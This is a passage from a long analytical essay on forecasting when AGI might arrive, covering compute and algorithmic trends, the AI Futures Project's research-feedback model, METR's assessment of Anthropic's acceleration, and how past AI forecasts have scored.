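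Progress could also slow as reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, takes up more of the training budget. It used only a small share of compute at first, so developers could increase it tenfold without increasing their total budget much. Once its share is large, it can grow only as fast as the budget does. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, predicted for this reason that the task horizon would return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, and Toby Ord has made a similar argument. METR's latest measurements show no slowdown yet, with the task horizon doubling every 3.6 months.

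The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) can be used to estimate roughly how much a slowdown would reduce progress. Cunningham and colleagues infer from Epoch AI's data that the index rises by 6.5 points for each unit of the natural logarithm of compute, or about 15 points for each tenfold increase. If better algorithms count the same as extra compute, recent growth in both should add about 17 points a year, slightly above the 14 that Epoch AI has measured. The last column of the table below uses the earlier finding that the 80% task horizon doubles with every five ECI points.

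| Training compute per year | Algorithmic efficiency per year | ECI points per year | Task horizon doubles every |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5-fold | 3-fold | 17 | 3.5 months |
| 1.5-fold | 3-fold | 10 | 6 months |
| 1.5-fold | 1.7-fold | 6 | 10 months |

In the middle row's scenario, budgets stop growing and only chips improve. In the bottom row's, algorithmic progress slows too, as it might if researchers need ever larger experiments to find better methods. AI would then advance at about the pace it did before reasoning models.

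Benjamin Todd of the career advice organization 80,000 Hours argues from this that if companies can sustain fast growth in compute only until about 2030, AGI will either arrive by around then or probably take much longer. The hazard rate would therefore be high until the early 2030s and then drop. An annual hazard rate of 10% for five years followed by 3% for twenty gives a 41% chance of AGI by the end of 2031 and 68% by the end of 2051. If the rate stayed at 10% throughout, the chance by the end of 2051 would be 93%.

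Experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey gave the opposite pattern, with the lowest hazard rate in the years before 2040. But Todd's argument depends on compute being the main cause of progress, and AI-assisted research could replace some of the lost growth.

### The AI Futures Project's model

The AI Futures Project tries to include that possibility. Its model simulates research feedback, the loop in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI:

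1. AI agents and human engineers write the code for experiments.
2. This code, the compute available for experiments and research taste, which is skill at choosing what to try, determine how fast algorithms improve.
3. Better algorithms and more training compute increase effective compute, which determines how capable the next AI systems are.
4. More capable systems do more of the coding, and later more of the choosing, so the next round of research goes faster.

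The first milestone is the automated coder, an AI that the leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers. To predict when it will arrive, the forecasters need to know how much effective compute it requires. They used to infer this from METR's task horizon alone. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project conceded that nobody knows which task horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. It added two other methods, one based on the leading company's revenue and the other on coding uplift, which is how many times faster engineers work with AI than without it.

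The uplift method gets the most weight, and a simplified version needs only three numbers. Daniel Kokotajlo's medians are an uplift of 2 today, an uplift of 20 for an automated coder, and five months for the extra speed (the uplift minus one) to double. The extra speed has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. The same calculation shows how much depends on each number:

| Assumption | Doublings needed | Time from August 2026 | Date |
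|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians | 4.2 | 21 months | Spring 2028 |
| Extra speed doubles every 3.5 months | 4.2 | 15 months | Late 2027 |
| An automated coder needs an uplift of 32 | 5.0 | 25 months | Autumn 2028 |
| Today's uplift is only 1.04 | 8.9 | 44 months | Spring 2030 |

The 1.04 is Kokotajlo's approximate lower bound, from a METR study that found uplifts of 1.04 to 1.2. The study probably underestimated uplift, because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. At the high end, Anthropic's staff reported an average uplift of 4 in April. Uncertainty about how much AI helps programmers today can therefore move the forecast by two years.

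In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030, according to AI Productivity's *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026). The August update moved the group's forecasts slightly earlier again. Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, thought the model's estimates of 70% by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035 were too confident, and lowered them to 60% and 80%.

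These probabilities assume that AI development goes as fast as technically possible, so they leave out government limits and voluntary pauses like OpenAI's. The group adopted this rule explicitly only in August, and its forecasters had been inconsistent about it before then. If a serious slowdown by law or agreement is likely, the probabilities should be lower.

Kokotajlo is somewhat encouraged that the three methods gave similar dates. But the same people chose the parameters for all three, and the group admits it may have been subconsciously biased towards its existing views. Lifland also looked at the simple uplift model's results before setting his uplift parameters. The agreement would be stronger evidence if separate teams had chosen the parameters.

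People who use the model also still disagree with each other. In a discussion on the AI Futures Project's blog, Lifland suspected that his biggest difference with Kokotajlo, outside the model's parameters, was intuition. Kokotajlo feels that extending the progress of coding agents leads to an automated coder in 2027 or 2028, and Lifland doesn't.

The path from an automated coder to AGI depends heavily on research taste, the ability to judge which experiments are worth running. Faster programming helps less without it. Halstead cites preliminary results from P-Zero Research, a company that tests this skill, in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts on tasks with checkable answers. In the August version, the group also changed its forecasting model so that AI benefits from better algorithms only after a new training run, which made the fastest transitions to AGI less likely.

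### Doublings that get shorter

The original forecast behind *AI 2027* relied more on the task horizon, and its result depended on an assumption about the speed of future doublings. Suppose the first doubling takes four months:

| Each doubling takes | Ten doublings | Twenty doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 10% less time than the last | 26 months | 35 months |
| The same time | 40 months | 80 months |
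| 10% more time than the last | 64 months | 229 months |

Ten doublings would take the task horizon from one working week to about 20 years of work. The first few doublings can't reliably show which of the three cases is right, because the second would take 3.6, 4 or 4.4 months depending on the case, and METR's measurements aren't nearly precise enough to tell these apart.

In June 2025 the pseudonymous blogger titotal published a long critique of the *AI 2027* forecast that concentrated on the case in which each doubling of the task horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. The total time for any number of doublings then never exceeds ten times the length of the first. If the first doubling takes four months, the task horizon becomes infinite after 40 months. The starting level hardly matters under this assumption. An AI with a task horizon a thousand times shorter would need ten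 more doublings, but these would add only nine months. Titotal argued that the forecasters had given little justification for such a powerful assumption, and that their curve fitted the past data badly.

Lifland, replying for the group, accepted several specific errors and revised the model, but he defended the idea that each doubling takes less time than the last. He argued that a person who can manage a five-year project needs few new skills to manage a ten-year one, so going from five years to ten may be easier for AI than going from one hour to two. He also argued that if AGI can do tasks of any length that people can do, its task horizon has no upper limit, and a curve with a constant doubling time would never reach that point.

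That is a reasonable argument for some acceleration at very long tasks, but it doesn't show when the acceleration begins or that it should be 10% per doubling. The group now cites disagreement over this point as a reason to rely less on the task horizon. Lifland had already discounted the old model. Its median for a superhuman coder, a slightly stronger milestone than the automated coder, was December 2028, but his own was 2030. FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting company that helped write the *AI 2027* timelines forecast, had expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long to arrive as the other forecasters expected.

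Over 25 years, even the slowest case in the table allows about 22 doublings, which would multiply the task horizon by more than four million. The dispute between titotal and the AI Futures Project therefore affects forecasts of AGI this decade more than forecasts of AGI by 2051, provided the doublings don't stop.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best outside evidence on research feedback comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. METR worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. According to quotations on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, thezvi, METR's staff saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal surveys, and records of training compute, algorithmic efficiency and spending on AI agents. They also interviewed about 15 key employees.

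METR measured progress with Anthropic's own version of the ECI and found that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR judges that progress on well-specified tasks in general is now roughly twice as fast as it was from March 2024 to October 2025, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributes about 80% of Anthropic's current acceleration to AI but considers that share very uncertain. If Anthropic's speed rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI caused 80% of the rise, its speed without AI would have been about 1.2. METR thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025 and that AI's contribution has grown since. AI mostly assists Anthropic's researchers and seldom makes progress alone.

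Outsiders can check little of this, because Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information and used that right heavily. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the cuts in a statement carried by ETV Bharat, arguing that the details were commercially sensitive and would show competitors how to go faster. He also wrote that many of METR's conclusions match his own. METR compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report with other internal data. It found that the public version understated the acceleration, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026).

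The measured speedup depends on which models METR includes. Anthropic reported a speedup of 1.7 in the document it published with its Haiku 5.5 model, and METR got a higher figure by adding new unreleased models. Mowshowitz accepts that anyone looking only at public models could see a single jump, at Claude Mythos Preview, followed by the old rate of progress. Epoch AI's index of the best public models has also risen fairly steadily since 2024, so Anthropic may have been catching up with its rivals as well as speeding up. METR acknowledges that Anthropic's progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the speedup.

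Self-reports from staff are much weaker evidence. In informal polls, Anthropic employees said that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. The company as a whole sped up by a factor of about two. Both figures could be right, since a researcher who writes code 12 times faster may still have to wait for an experiment to finish. METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic in May for relying on a staff survey, objecting that the survey was small and that people seldom answer such questions accurately. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research long before automating all of it.

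Records of completed work avoid some of these problems, but it is hard to infer research output from them. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, infers from this that coding agents have more than doubled the average researcher's output. He assumes a line of code is still worth as much as before, and others at METR disagree with his conclusion. Anthropic also tracks the share of its research done by AI. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* explains that "leads" means Claude completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude was not fully autonomous in any area Anthropic measured.

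### Spending as a rival explanation

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speedup, but companies can also make faster progress by hiring more people and running more experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of the compute OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. They also report that staff numbers at the leading companies have been doubling or tripling each year.

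Running AI agents for research is both an input and a form of feedback. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. This is feedback in one sense, because better models made the increase worthwhile. But OpenAI also moved compute from other uses, and the share can grow 100-fold again only if it is still below 1%. If much of Anthropic's speedup came from a similar shift, part of it was a one-time gain, and the pace could level off once agents have as much compute as they can use productively.

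If better AI is the main cause of the speedup, each new model should speed up the next one further. If spending is the main cause, the speedup should last only as long as the inputs keep growing, and money and power limit that growth. METR's 80% does not show which explanation is right, because AI agents can do the extra work in either case. Anthropic's figures for agent spending would help, but they are not public.

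### Whether the loop can sustain itself

Cunningham and colleagues try to separate these possibilities with a condition for self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress keeps speeding up even if the number of researchers and the amount of compute stay fixed. Fully automating research would not guarantee this, because progress could still slow down if the difficulty of finding new ideas rose quickly enough. Acceleration could also happen while research still involves some human help.

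The condition multiplies three quantities:

*r* × *u* × *c* > 1.

Here *r* is the return to research, meaning the long-run percentage rise in algorithmic efficiency when research effort rises by 1%. *u* is the proportional gain in research effort from one more ECI point. *c*, which they put at 6.5, is the number of ECI points gained per unit of the logarithm of algorithmic efficiency.

They estimate *r* by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by that of research effort. Both have roughly tripled each year, so *r* is about 1. The loop then sustains itself if *u* is above 0.15, that is, if each ECI point adds more than 15% to research effort. Claude Opus 4.8 scores about one point more than Opus 4.7, so for the loop to sustain itself, switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

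To estimate the actual gain roughly, they compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 16 points lower and gave programmers no clear benefit when it came out in February 2025. Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold gain, which works out to 9% per point, below the threshold. The fourfold figure is probably too high, and faster engineers do not increase total research effort by the same factor. With a twofold gain, each point would add only about 4%.

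At 9%, feedback is too weak to sustain itself but still matters. A 1% improvement in algorithms would lead to a further improvement of about 0.6%, then 0.3%, and so on, for a total of about 2.4%. Feedback of that strength would eventually make algorithmic progress more than twice as fast. Anthropic's speedup is therefore compatible with a loop that fades out when companies stop adding people and chips.

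The threshold is sensitive to *r*, which nobody has measured well since 2024:

| Algorithmic efficiency per year | Research effort per year | Research gain needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3-fold | 15% |
| 10-fold | 3-fold | 7% |
| 3-fold | 10-fold | 32% |

Cunningham and colleagues use the first row. The second uses a tenfold rate of algorithmic progress, which is one of the published estimates they list and would put their 9% above the threshold. The third shows what would happen if companies have recently increased research effort much faster than tripling it, as OpenAI's spending on coding agents suggests they might have. The direction of the result depends on which estimates one accepts. In a note on the paper, METR (2026) calls the calibration very loose and says it cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

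The gain per point is also unlikely to stay constant. AI that cannot program adds nothing to research, but each improvement may add a lot once AI handles most of the work. Anthropic's polls are weak evidence of this. At 15% a point, research effort doubles after five points. If Anthropic's total research effort had doubled along with its employees' self-reported productivity, and the newer model was less than five points better, the loop would already have crossed the threshold. METR's view of the polls is a good reason not to conclude that yet.

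Several bottlenecks could weaken the loop again. Suppose two processes each account for half the cost of training, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process became free, total efficiency would only double. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, which ends unless AI starts to help with the other process. Experiments might also need more compute as models grow, or developers might run short of good data. METR saw no serious bottleneck that would prevent further progress at Anthropic in the next 12 months. But it is not confident in that conclusion, and it changed its mind about the possible bottlenecks several times during the assessment.

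Some early evidence suggests that AI agents' independent improvements to algorithms may quickly bring diminishing returns, because agents find the easy gains first. METR has proposed a measure of optimization ability called the expenditure horizon and applied it to NanoGPT, a program for training a small language model. Like METR's other automatically scored tasks, this test does not require agents to choose a research direction.

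A narrow loop might not lead to AGI either. Making algorithms more efficient requires skills that computers can test, and AI could become superb at these while improving slowly at managing people or judging a legal dispute. Cunningham and colleagues think a self-sustaining acceleration is more likely in the near term in such narrow abilities than in all abilities. A narrow acceleration could still lead to AGI if the systems found a method that let AI learn any job from little experience, but rising scores on programming tests would not be evidence that they had found one.

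### Why feedback shortens the range of a forecast

When AI speeds up AI research, forecasts go out of date sooner. A forecaster who can predict what AI will be like over the next 30 ECI points can see two years ahead if progress is 15 points a year, but only one year ahead if it is 30. Even with access to Anthropic's internal data, METR assessed bottlenecks only 12 months ahead. Public forecasts start further behind because they rely on models that companies may have finished training months earlier.

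When AI helps improve AI, a small error in estimating the strength of this feedback can cause a large error in the forecast. If each 1% improvement in algorithms leads to another 0.2%, which leads to further gains in the same proportion, the total improvement is 1.25%. At 0.3% the total is about 1.4%, so mistaking one for the other changes the forecast little. But raising the figure from 0.8% to 0.9% doubles the total from 5% to 10%, and at 1% the total grows without limit. Better data may not make forecasts more accurate, because estimates must become more precise as AI contributes more to research.

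If the loop turns out to be weak, forecasts become vague in another way. The AI Futures Project told a reader that evidence that an automated coder will arrive later could make it less certain about the date. Compute and the number of researchers will probably grow more slowly in later years, so the same remaining progress would take longer and the probability would spread over more years.

A forecaster who takes both possibilities seriously will have an unstable median. Suppose she gives a 40% chance that feedback is strong enough to produce AGI by the end of 2035, and otherwise assumes a hazard rate of 2% a year from 2027. Her median is the end of 2035, and her probability of AGI by the end of 2051 is 64%. If new evidence lowers her 40% estimate to 30%, her median moves to 2043, while her probability for 2051 falls only to 58%.

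## How forecasts about AI have scored

Researchers have been forecasting human-level AI since the 1950s, and many of their predicted dates have passed. Forecasts of test scores and revenue a year or two ahead can now be checked every few months. The early forecasters mostly expected human-level AI too soon, while most people who forecast AI's progress for 2025 and 2026 underestimated it.

### The first predictions

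The most quoted failed forecast is by Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, who wrote that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do." Writers often date this to 1965, but Muehlhauser (2016), who looked up many early predictions in their original sources, dates it to 1960. He doubts that Simon meant anything like AGI, because Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in rough manual work, some kinds of problem solving and face-to-face services. In economics, however, the two ideas are compatible, since workers can have a comparative advantage even over machines that do everything better. Whether or not Simon meant AGI, no machine came close to fulfilling his forecast by 1980.

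A more extreme prediction may not be genuine. *Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970), an article in Life magazine, quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it and wrote a long rebuttal. Muehlhauser gives other reasons to distrust the article, which calls Alan Turing "Ronald" and claims that a robot could travel about the moon for months when it could barely get down a straight corridor. Minsky did write in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation, which was also too early.

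In 1959 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, which gives a range of 1972 to 1989. By 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent machine" around 1994, give or take ten years. In those 11 years his central date had moved 15 years later, from 1979 to 1994. Both ranges have now passed.

Computer scientists as a group were more cautious. In a 1972 survey of 67 of them in Britain and America, 27% expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% later than that. AI Impacts' *Michie and overoptimism* points out that these answers don't look especially optimistic. Treating the shares as probabilities gives a 27% chance by 1992 and 59% by 2022, with Brier scores of 0.07 and 0.35. The first is good, but the second is worse than the 0.25 that a constant 50% forecast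 would get. The conversion is rough because the survey did not measure how confident anyone was.

Some sceptics made good forecasts. In 1961 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, suggested that pattern recognition and translation might need a different type of computer from any then in use. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus published a long critique of AI, which Muehlhauser judges largely correct, for roughly the right reasons.

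Muehlhauser found evidence of only one big wave of AI researchers promising human-level machines, from 1956 to about 1973, though people often say they have done so again and again. The excitement of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems, programs for narrow jobs such as configuring computer orders. The collection of predictions he examined contains only three individual forecasts of human-level AI published between 1971 and 1992.

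### Always twenty years away

In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) analysed 257 AI predictions made since 1950, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of those 95 to a single year, using the midpoint when someone gave a range. He and Sotala then tested two popular theories about such predictions.

One theory is that people predict AI will arrive just before they die, in time to save them. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the predictor's lifespan in 55 cases, and only 12 of the predicted dates fell within five years of the expected death. The data better fit a second theory, that people always predict AI is 15 to 25 years away. Just over a third of the predictions were for 16 to 25 years ahead, and the 15 predictions that had already failed followed a similar pattern.

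Their best-known finding was that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's, with 21 of 62 experts and 13 of 33 non-experts predicting that AI was 16 to 25 years away. The finding came from a spreadsheet error, as they have since agreed. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains that they thought a column identified experts, when it recorded how each person had reached the prediction. Its "expert authority" label covered both experts who gave no reasons and non-experts who relied on experts. The futurist Ray Kurzweil and four others appeared in both groups.

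Armstrong then sorted the predictions by the kind of person who made them:

| Group | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

The groups differ, though Armstrong calls the data incredibly sparse. The cluster at 10 to 25 years remains in every group except the last.

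The collection is also a poor sample of opinion. About 70% of the individual forecasts Muehlhauser examined came from the first AI scientists, a close circle of 1990s futurists, or people one writer interviewed in 2011 and 2012. In *Accuracy of AI Predictions*, AI Impacts expects any such collection to be biased toward early dates, partly because optimistic predictions are more likely to be published, but still considers AI predictions fairly informative. Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014) are more critical in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, where they found expert judgement overconfident and inferior to models.

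It can be reasonable to keep forecasting that AGI is 20 years away. If AGI had a 3.4% chance of arriving each year, given that it hadn't already arrived, its median date would always be 20 years off. But someone who believed this in 1956 would have given AGI a 91% chance of arriving by 2026, so the usual forecast of 20 years was probably too early for most of that time.

### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

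Recent forecasts are easier to score because they concern published numbers. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers 421 people who answered a survey by the website AI Digest. These respondents were unusually bullish, and half of them expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel includes more cautious people. Benjamin Todd, who joined that panel in August 2025, compared its forecasts and his own with the results in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026).

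| Question | Forecaster | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics), end of 2025 | AI Digest survey | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (using a computer), end of 2025 | AI Digest survey | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (computer security), end of 2025 | AI Digest survey | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software), end of 2025 | AI Digest survey | 88% | 80.9% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | AI Digest survey | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
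| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | Most forecasters, according to Todd | 4% | 5.7% |
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | Todd | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming), end of 2026 | Todd | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% task horizon, end of 2026 | Experts, superforecasters | 3.4 hours, 3.5 hours | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
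| AI solves a major open mathematics problem | AI researchers in December 2024 | About 2054 | OpenAI claimed one in September 2026, not yet validated |

Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI most, while AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. His rule of thumb is that whatever these leaders expect in six months will happen in six to 18 months.

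Epoch AI confirms his figure of about 40% for the best FrontierMath score at the end of 2025. PyTorchKR's *AI 현황 보고서(State of AI) 2026* (2026) gives combined revenue of $105 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic in late summer, which is consistent with his figure of $100 billion in July. He slightly overstates progress on the task horizon. He writes that AI had reached three hours in April, but the Forecasting Research Institute dates METR's measurement of 3 hours 6 minutes to 8 May. That measurement was still just short of both medians in the table.

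The task horizon stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April 2026. The panel's median forecast of 3.4 hours by the end of the year implies one doubling every seven months, roughly the average rate since 2019. METR's doubling time of 131 days would have given 5.8 hours, close to Todd's own forecast of six.

Todd made the same mistake earlier. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress of the previous year would last, and he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread how benchmark scores rise. If the odds that a model solves a problem double every four months, a score that starts at 2% will reach 14% after one year, 57% after two and 91% after three. Someone who expected the first year's 12-point gain to repeat would forecast 26% for the second year, less than half the actual score.

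The AI Digest's respondents did better on benchmarks. They were almost exactly right about FrontierMath and too high on SWE-bench Verified, so forecasters did not always underestimate AI. They did less well on whether OpenAI would raise its official risk levels for cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Their median forecasts were 60%, 65% and 30%, and OpenAI raised all three. These forecasts have a Brier score of 0.26, about the same as answering 50% each time, but three questions are far too few to judge skill.

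The largest apparent miss was in mathematics. According to Todd, the AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a median of about 2054 for AI solving an unsolved problem like the Millennium Prize Problems. OpenAI announced a solution to one of these, the problem on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, 21 months later. Formal validation could take several years, so the forecast may still prove right on this problem. Todd had given a 7% chance of this by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few people to predict such progress, and Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy."

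### The grading of AI 2027

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the pace of actual AI progress with the pace in their own scenario. A score of 100% means that progress is keeping up with the scenario, and 50% means that it is half as fast. In February 2026 they put the overall figure at 65%, preferring to average by category first. The individual predictions had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

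By July, new data had raised the group's overall figure to about 75% of the scenario's pace, and Todd, citing the group's August update, gives 70% to 90%. Events that take 24 months in the scenario would take 37 months at 65% of its pace, 32 at 75% and 27 at 90%.

The single figure hides large differences:

- On SWE-bench Verified, the scenario had AI scoring 85% by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%.
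- OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion at the end of 2025, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.
- The leading company's valuation was supposed to reach $500 billion in June 2025. OpenAI's did so in October.
- METR's 80% task horizon grew at 104% of the pace of the group's central forecast, but at only 66% of the pace on the graph it had published, which contained an error.

Revenue has since moved further ahead of the scenario. Todd reports that Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year in September 2026, compared with $38 billion for the scenario's leading company at that point.

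By this measure, *AI 2027* was one of the more accurate forecasts of its first 18 months, though its authors did the main grading. Progress could also be expected to fall somewhat behind the scenario, which follows its authors' most likely dates rather than their later median dates. The grades cannot yet test its central claim, that AI would automate its own development during 2027 and then improve much faster. Progress at 75% of the scenario's pace before that point is compatible with either a later acceleration or none.

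### Forecasts that were too high

Forecasters have also overestimated AI progress, mostly on measures other than benchmarks. Open Philanthropy studied forecasts from a Metaculus tournament with money at stake and found that participants underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power, research publication measures and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators.

The AI Digest's respondents also overestimated public concern. Their median forecast was that 2% of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, but only about 0.6% did. Some who forecast more than 5% had expected AI to disrupt the job market. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now, and he considers that forecast correct.

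Consumer products have disappointed as well. Observer (2026) reports that web browsers with built-in AI agents, from Perplexity and OpenAI, struggled to gain users in 2025. A trial of Walmart purchases through OpenAI's Instant Checkout also had underwhelming results.

Dario Amodei said in January 2026 that AI was six to 12 months from handling most software engineering from start to finish. Six months have passed, and agents working alone were still failing most of OpenAI's longer research tasks in October, which suggests that the six-month estimate was too early. Todd's rule would widen the forecast to between six months and three years, which leaves little precision.

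Numerical thresholds make it easier to see when a forecast has failed. The investor Nathan Benaich makes predictions every year in his State of AI Report and grades them a year later (Benaich, *The State of AI Report 2026*, 2026). Jason Lee's *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (2026) gives last year's results as two right, five partly right and three wrong. One of the wrong predictions was that AI agents that shop for people would account for 5% of a large retailer's online sales. The agents did buy things, but their share was below 5%.

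The latest report makes nine predictions for the next 12 months. The last is just "AGI 2027," with no definition of AGI, so even an author who grades everything else cannot grade it. Lee expects that a year from now some people will say AGI has arrived and others will say it is far away, with no way to prove either side wrong. He grants that the line may be more of a slogan than a forecast, and that choosing a definition would largely have decided the answer. But a forecaster who chooses a definition can still turn out to be wrong under it.

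### What short-range errors imply for 25 years

Forecasters made large errors on AI benchmarks over only one or two years, which looks like a bad sign for forecasts that reach 25. But the errors mostly leaned the same way, plausibly because forecasters doubted that the faster trend would last. Forecasters can correct for an error like that, whereas random errors would have taught them little except to widen their ranges.

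It is hard to know how far to apply the correction. Suppose Ruth, the invented forecaster who gives AGI a 61% chance by 2051, decides that progress takes only two-thirds as long as she had assumed. Her chance by 2051 rises to about 75%, assuming her original forecast had a constant hazard rate of 3.4% a year after 2051. If she instead assumes that AI will progress at 65% of the pace she expected, as it first seemed to do relative to the forecasts in *AI 2027*, the chance falls to about 47%. Her median date moves from 2044 to 2038 in the first case and to 2054 in the second.

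Recent benchmark results support the first correction, and the failed predictions of the 1960s support the second. Neither record is decisive, because the recent forecasts concern current methods but not AGI, while Simon and Minsky were forecasting AGI itself at a time when AI methods and computers had little in common with today's.

The three recent misses are also closer to one observation than to three independent ones. FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro and METR's tasks all test the reasoning and programming skills that improved quickly after 2024. Underestimating that improvement was enough to make forecasts on all three too low.

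Errors measured in points can be misleading too. In the example where the odds double every four months, the forecast of 26% was 31 points too low, but the model reached 26% only about eight months earlier than forecast. Scores rise steeply in the middle of a benchmark's range, so a small error in timing there becomes a large error in points. Todd's FrontierMath forecast was off by more than eight months. He expected 97% in 2030, and AI had reached 94% by September 2026.

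Even a forecaster who predicts every benchmark correctly could be badly wrong about AGI. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 forecast higher scores than the others but were no more accurate overall. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, who expects AGI much sooner than Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize. A crucial difference between them is how much they think benchmarks reveal about progress towards AGI, so better scores alone would not settle their disagreement.

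If AI masters mathematics 20 years earlier than forecast but takes as long as expected to learn to manage a large project, AGI arrives no sooner, because AGI requires both skills. The early success in mathematics would matter to a forecast of AGI only if it helped AI learn project management or showed that the same methods could.

Revenue is harder to dismiss because it reflects what customers find useful, and even the AI Digest's bullish respondents forecast only about half the actual figure. Epoch AI suggests that AI may be even more important than people thought, despite the hype. But a company could earn high revenue without AGI, just as it could meet the profit threshold in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft without it.

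Forecasts of AGI itself have a much shorter record. Only two full, non-overlapping 25-year windows have passed since the Dartmouth workshop, from 1957 to 1981 and from 1982 to 2006, and AGI did not arrive in either. If the chance of AGI had been 61% in each window, the chance of it arriving in neither would have been 15%. That figure would have been 64% if the chance per window had been 20%, and 90% if it had been 5%. The record therefore counts against having been as confident as Ruth in 1956 or 1981, but it gives little reason to prefer a forecast of 5% to one of 20%.

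## Disputed abilities and the evidence that would bear on them

The main reason to expect AGI late, however well AI does on benchmarks, is that current training methods may be unable to produce some necessary ability, even with bigger models and more data. Developers train a large language model (LLM) to predict text, then improve it by trial and error on tasks with checkable answers. If that isn't enough, AGI won't arrive until researchers find another method.

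### What the critics think is missing

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who helped develop modern neural networks, said in a Paris talk in September 2026 that LLMs are very limited and not a viable path to human-like intelligence (Alliancy, *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine*, 2026). An LLM mostly learns which words follow which. LeCun wants AI to learn a "world model", an internal representation of its surroundings that it can use to predict what will happen next. He has left Meta to work on an alternative to LLMs at his startup AMI (Dina, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, 2026). In October 2024 he said that getting his approach to work would take years, if not a decade. He doubts that LLMs could endanger humanity, partly because he thinks little of their abilities, and he has "zero concerns" about human extinction (Forlini, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about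 human extinction*, 2026).

Gary Marcus argues that neural networks do well on cases that resemble their training data and badly on unfamiliar ones. He wants to combine them with symbolic methods, in which a program applies explicit rules. In May 2026 he called the alarm over Claude Mythos Preview misplaced. In the bet he offered Musk, he predicted slow progress only until 2029, not for the full 25 years.

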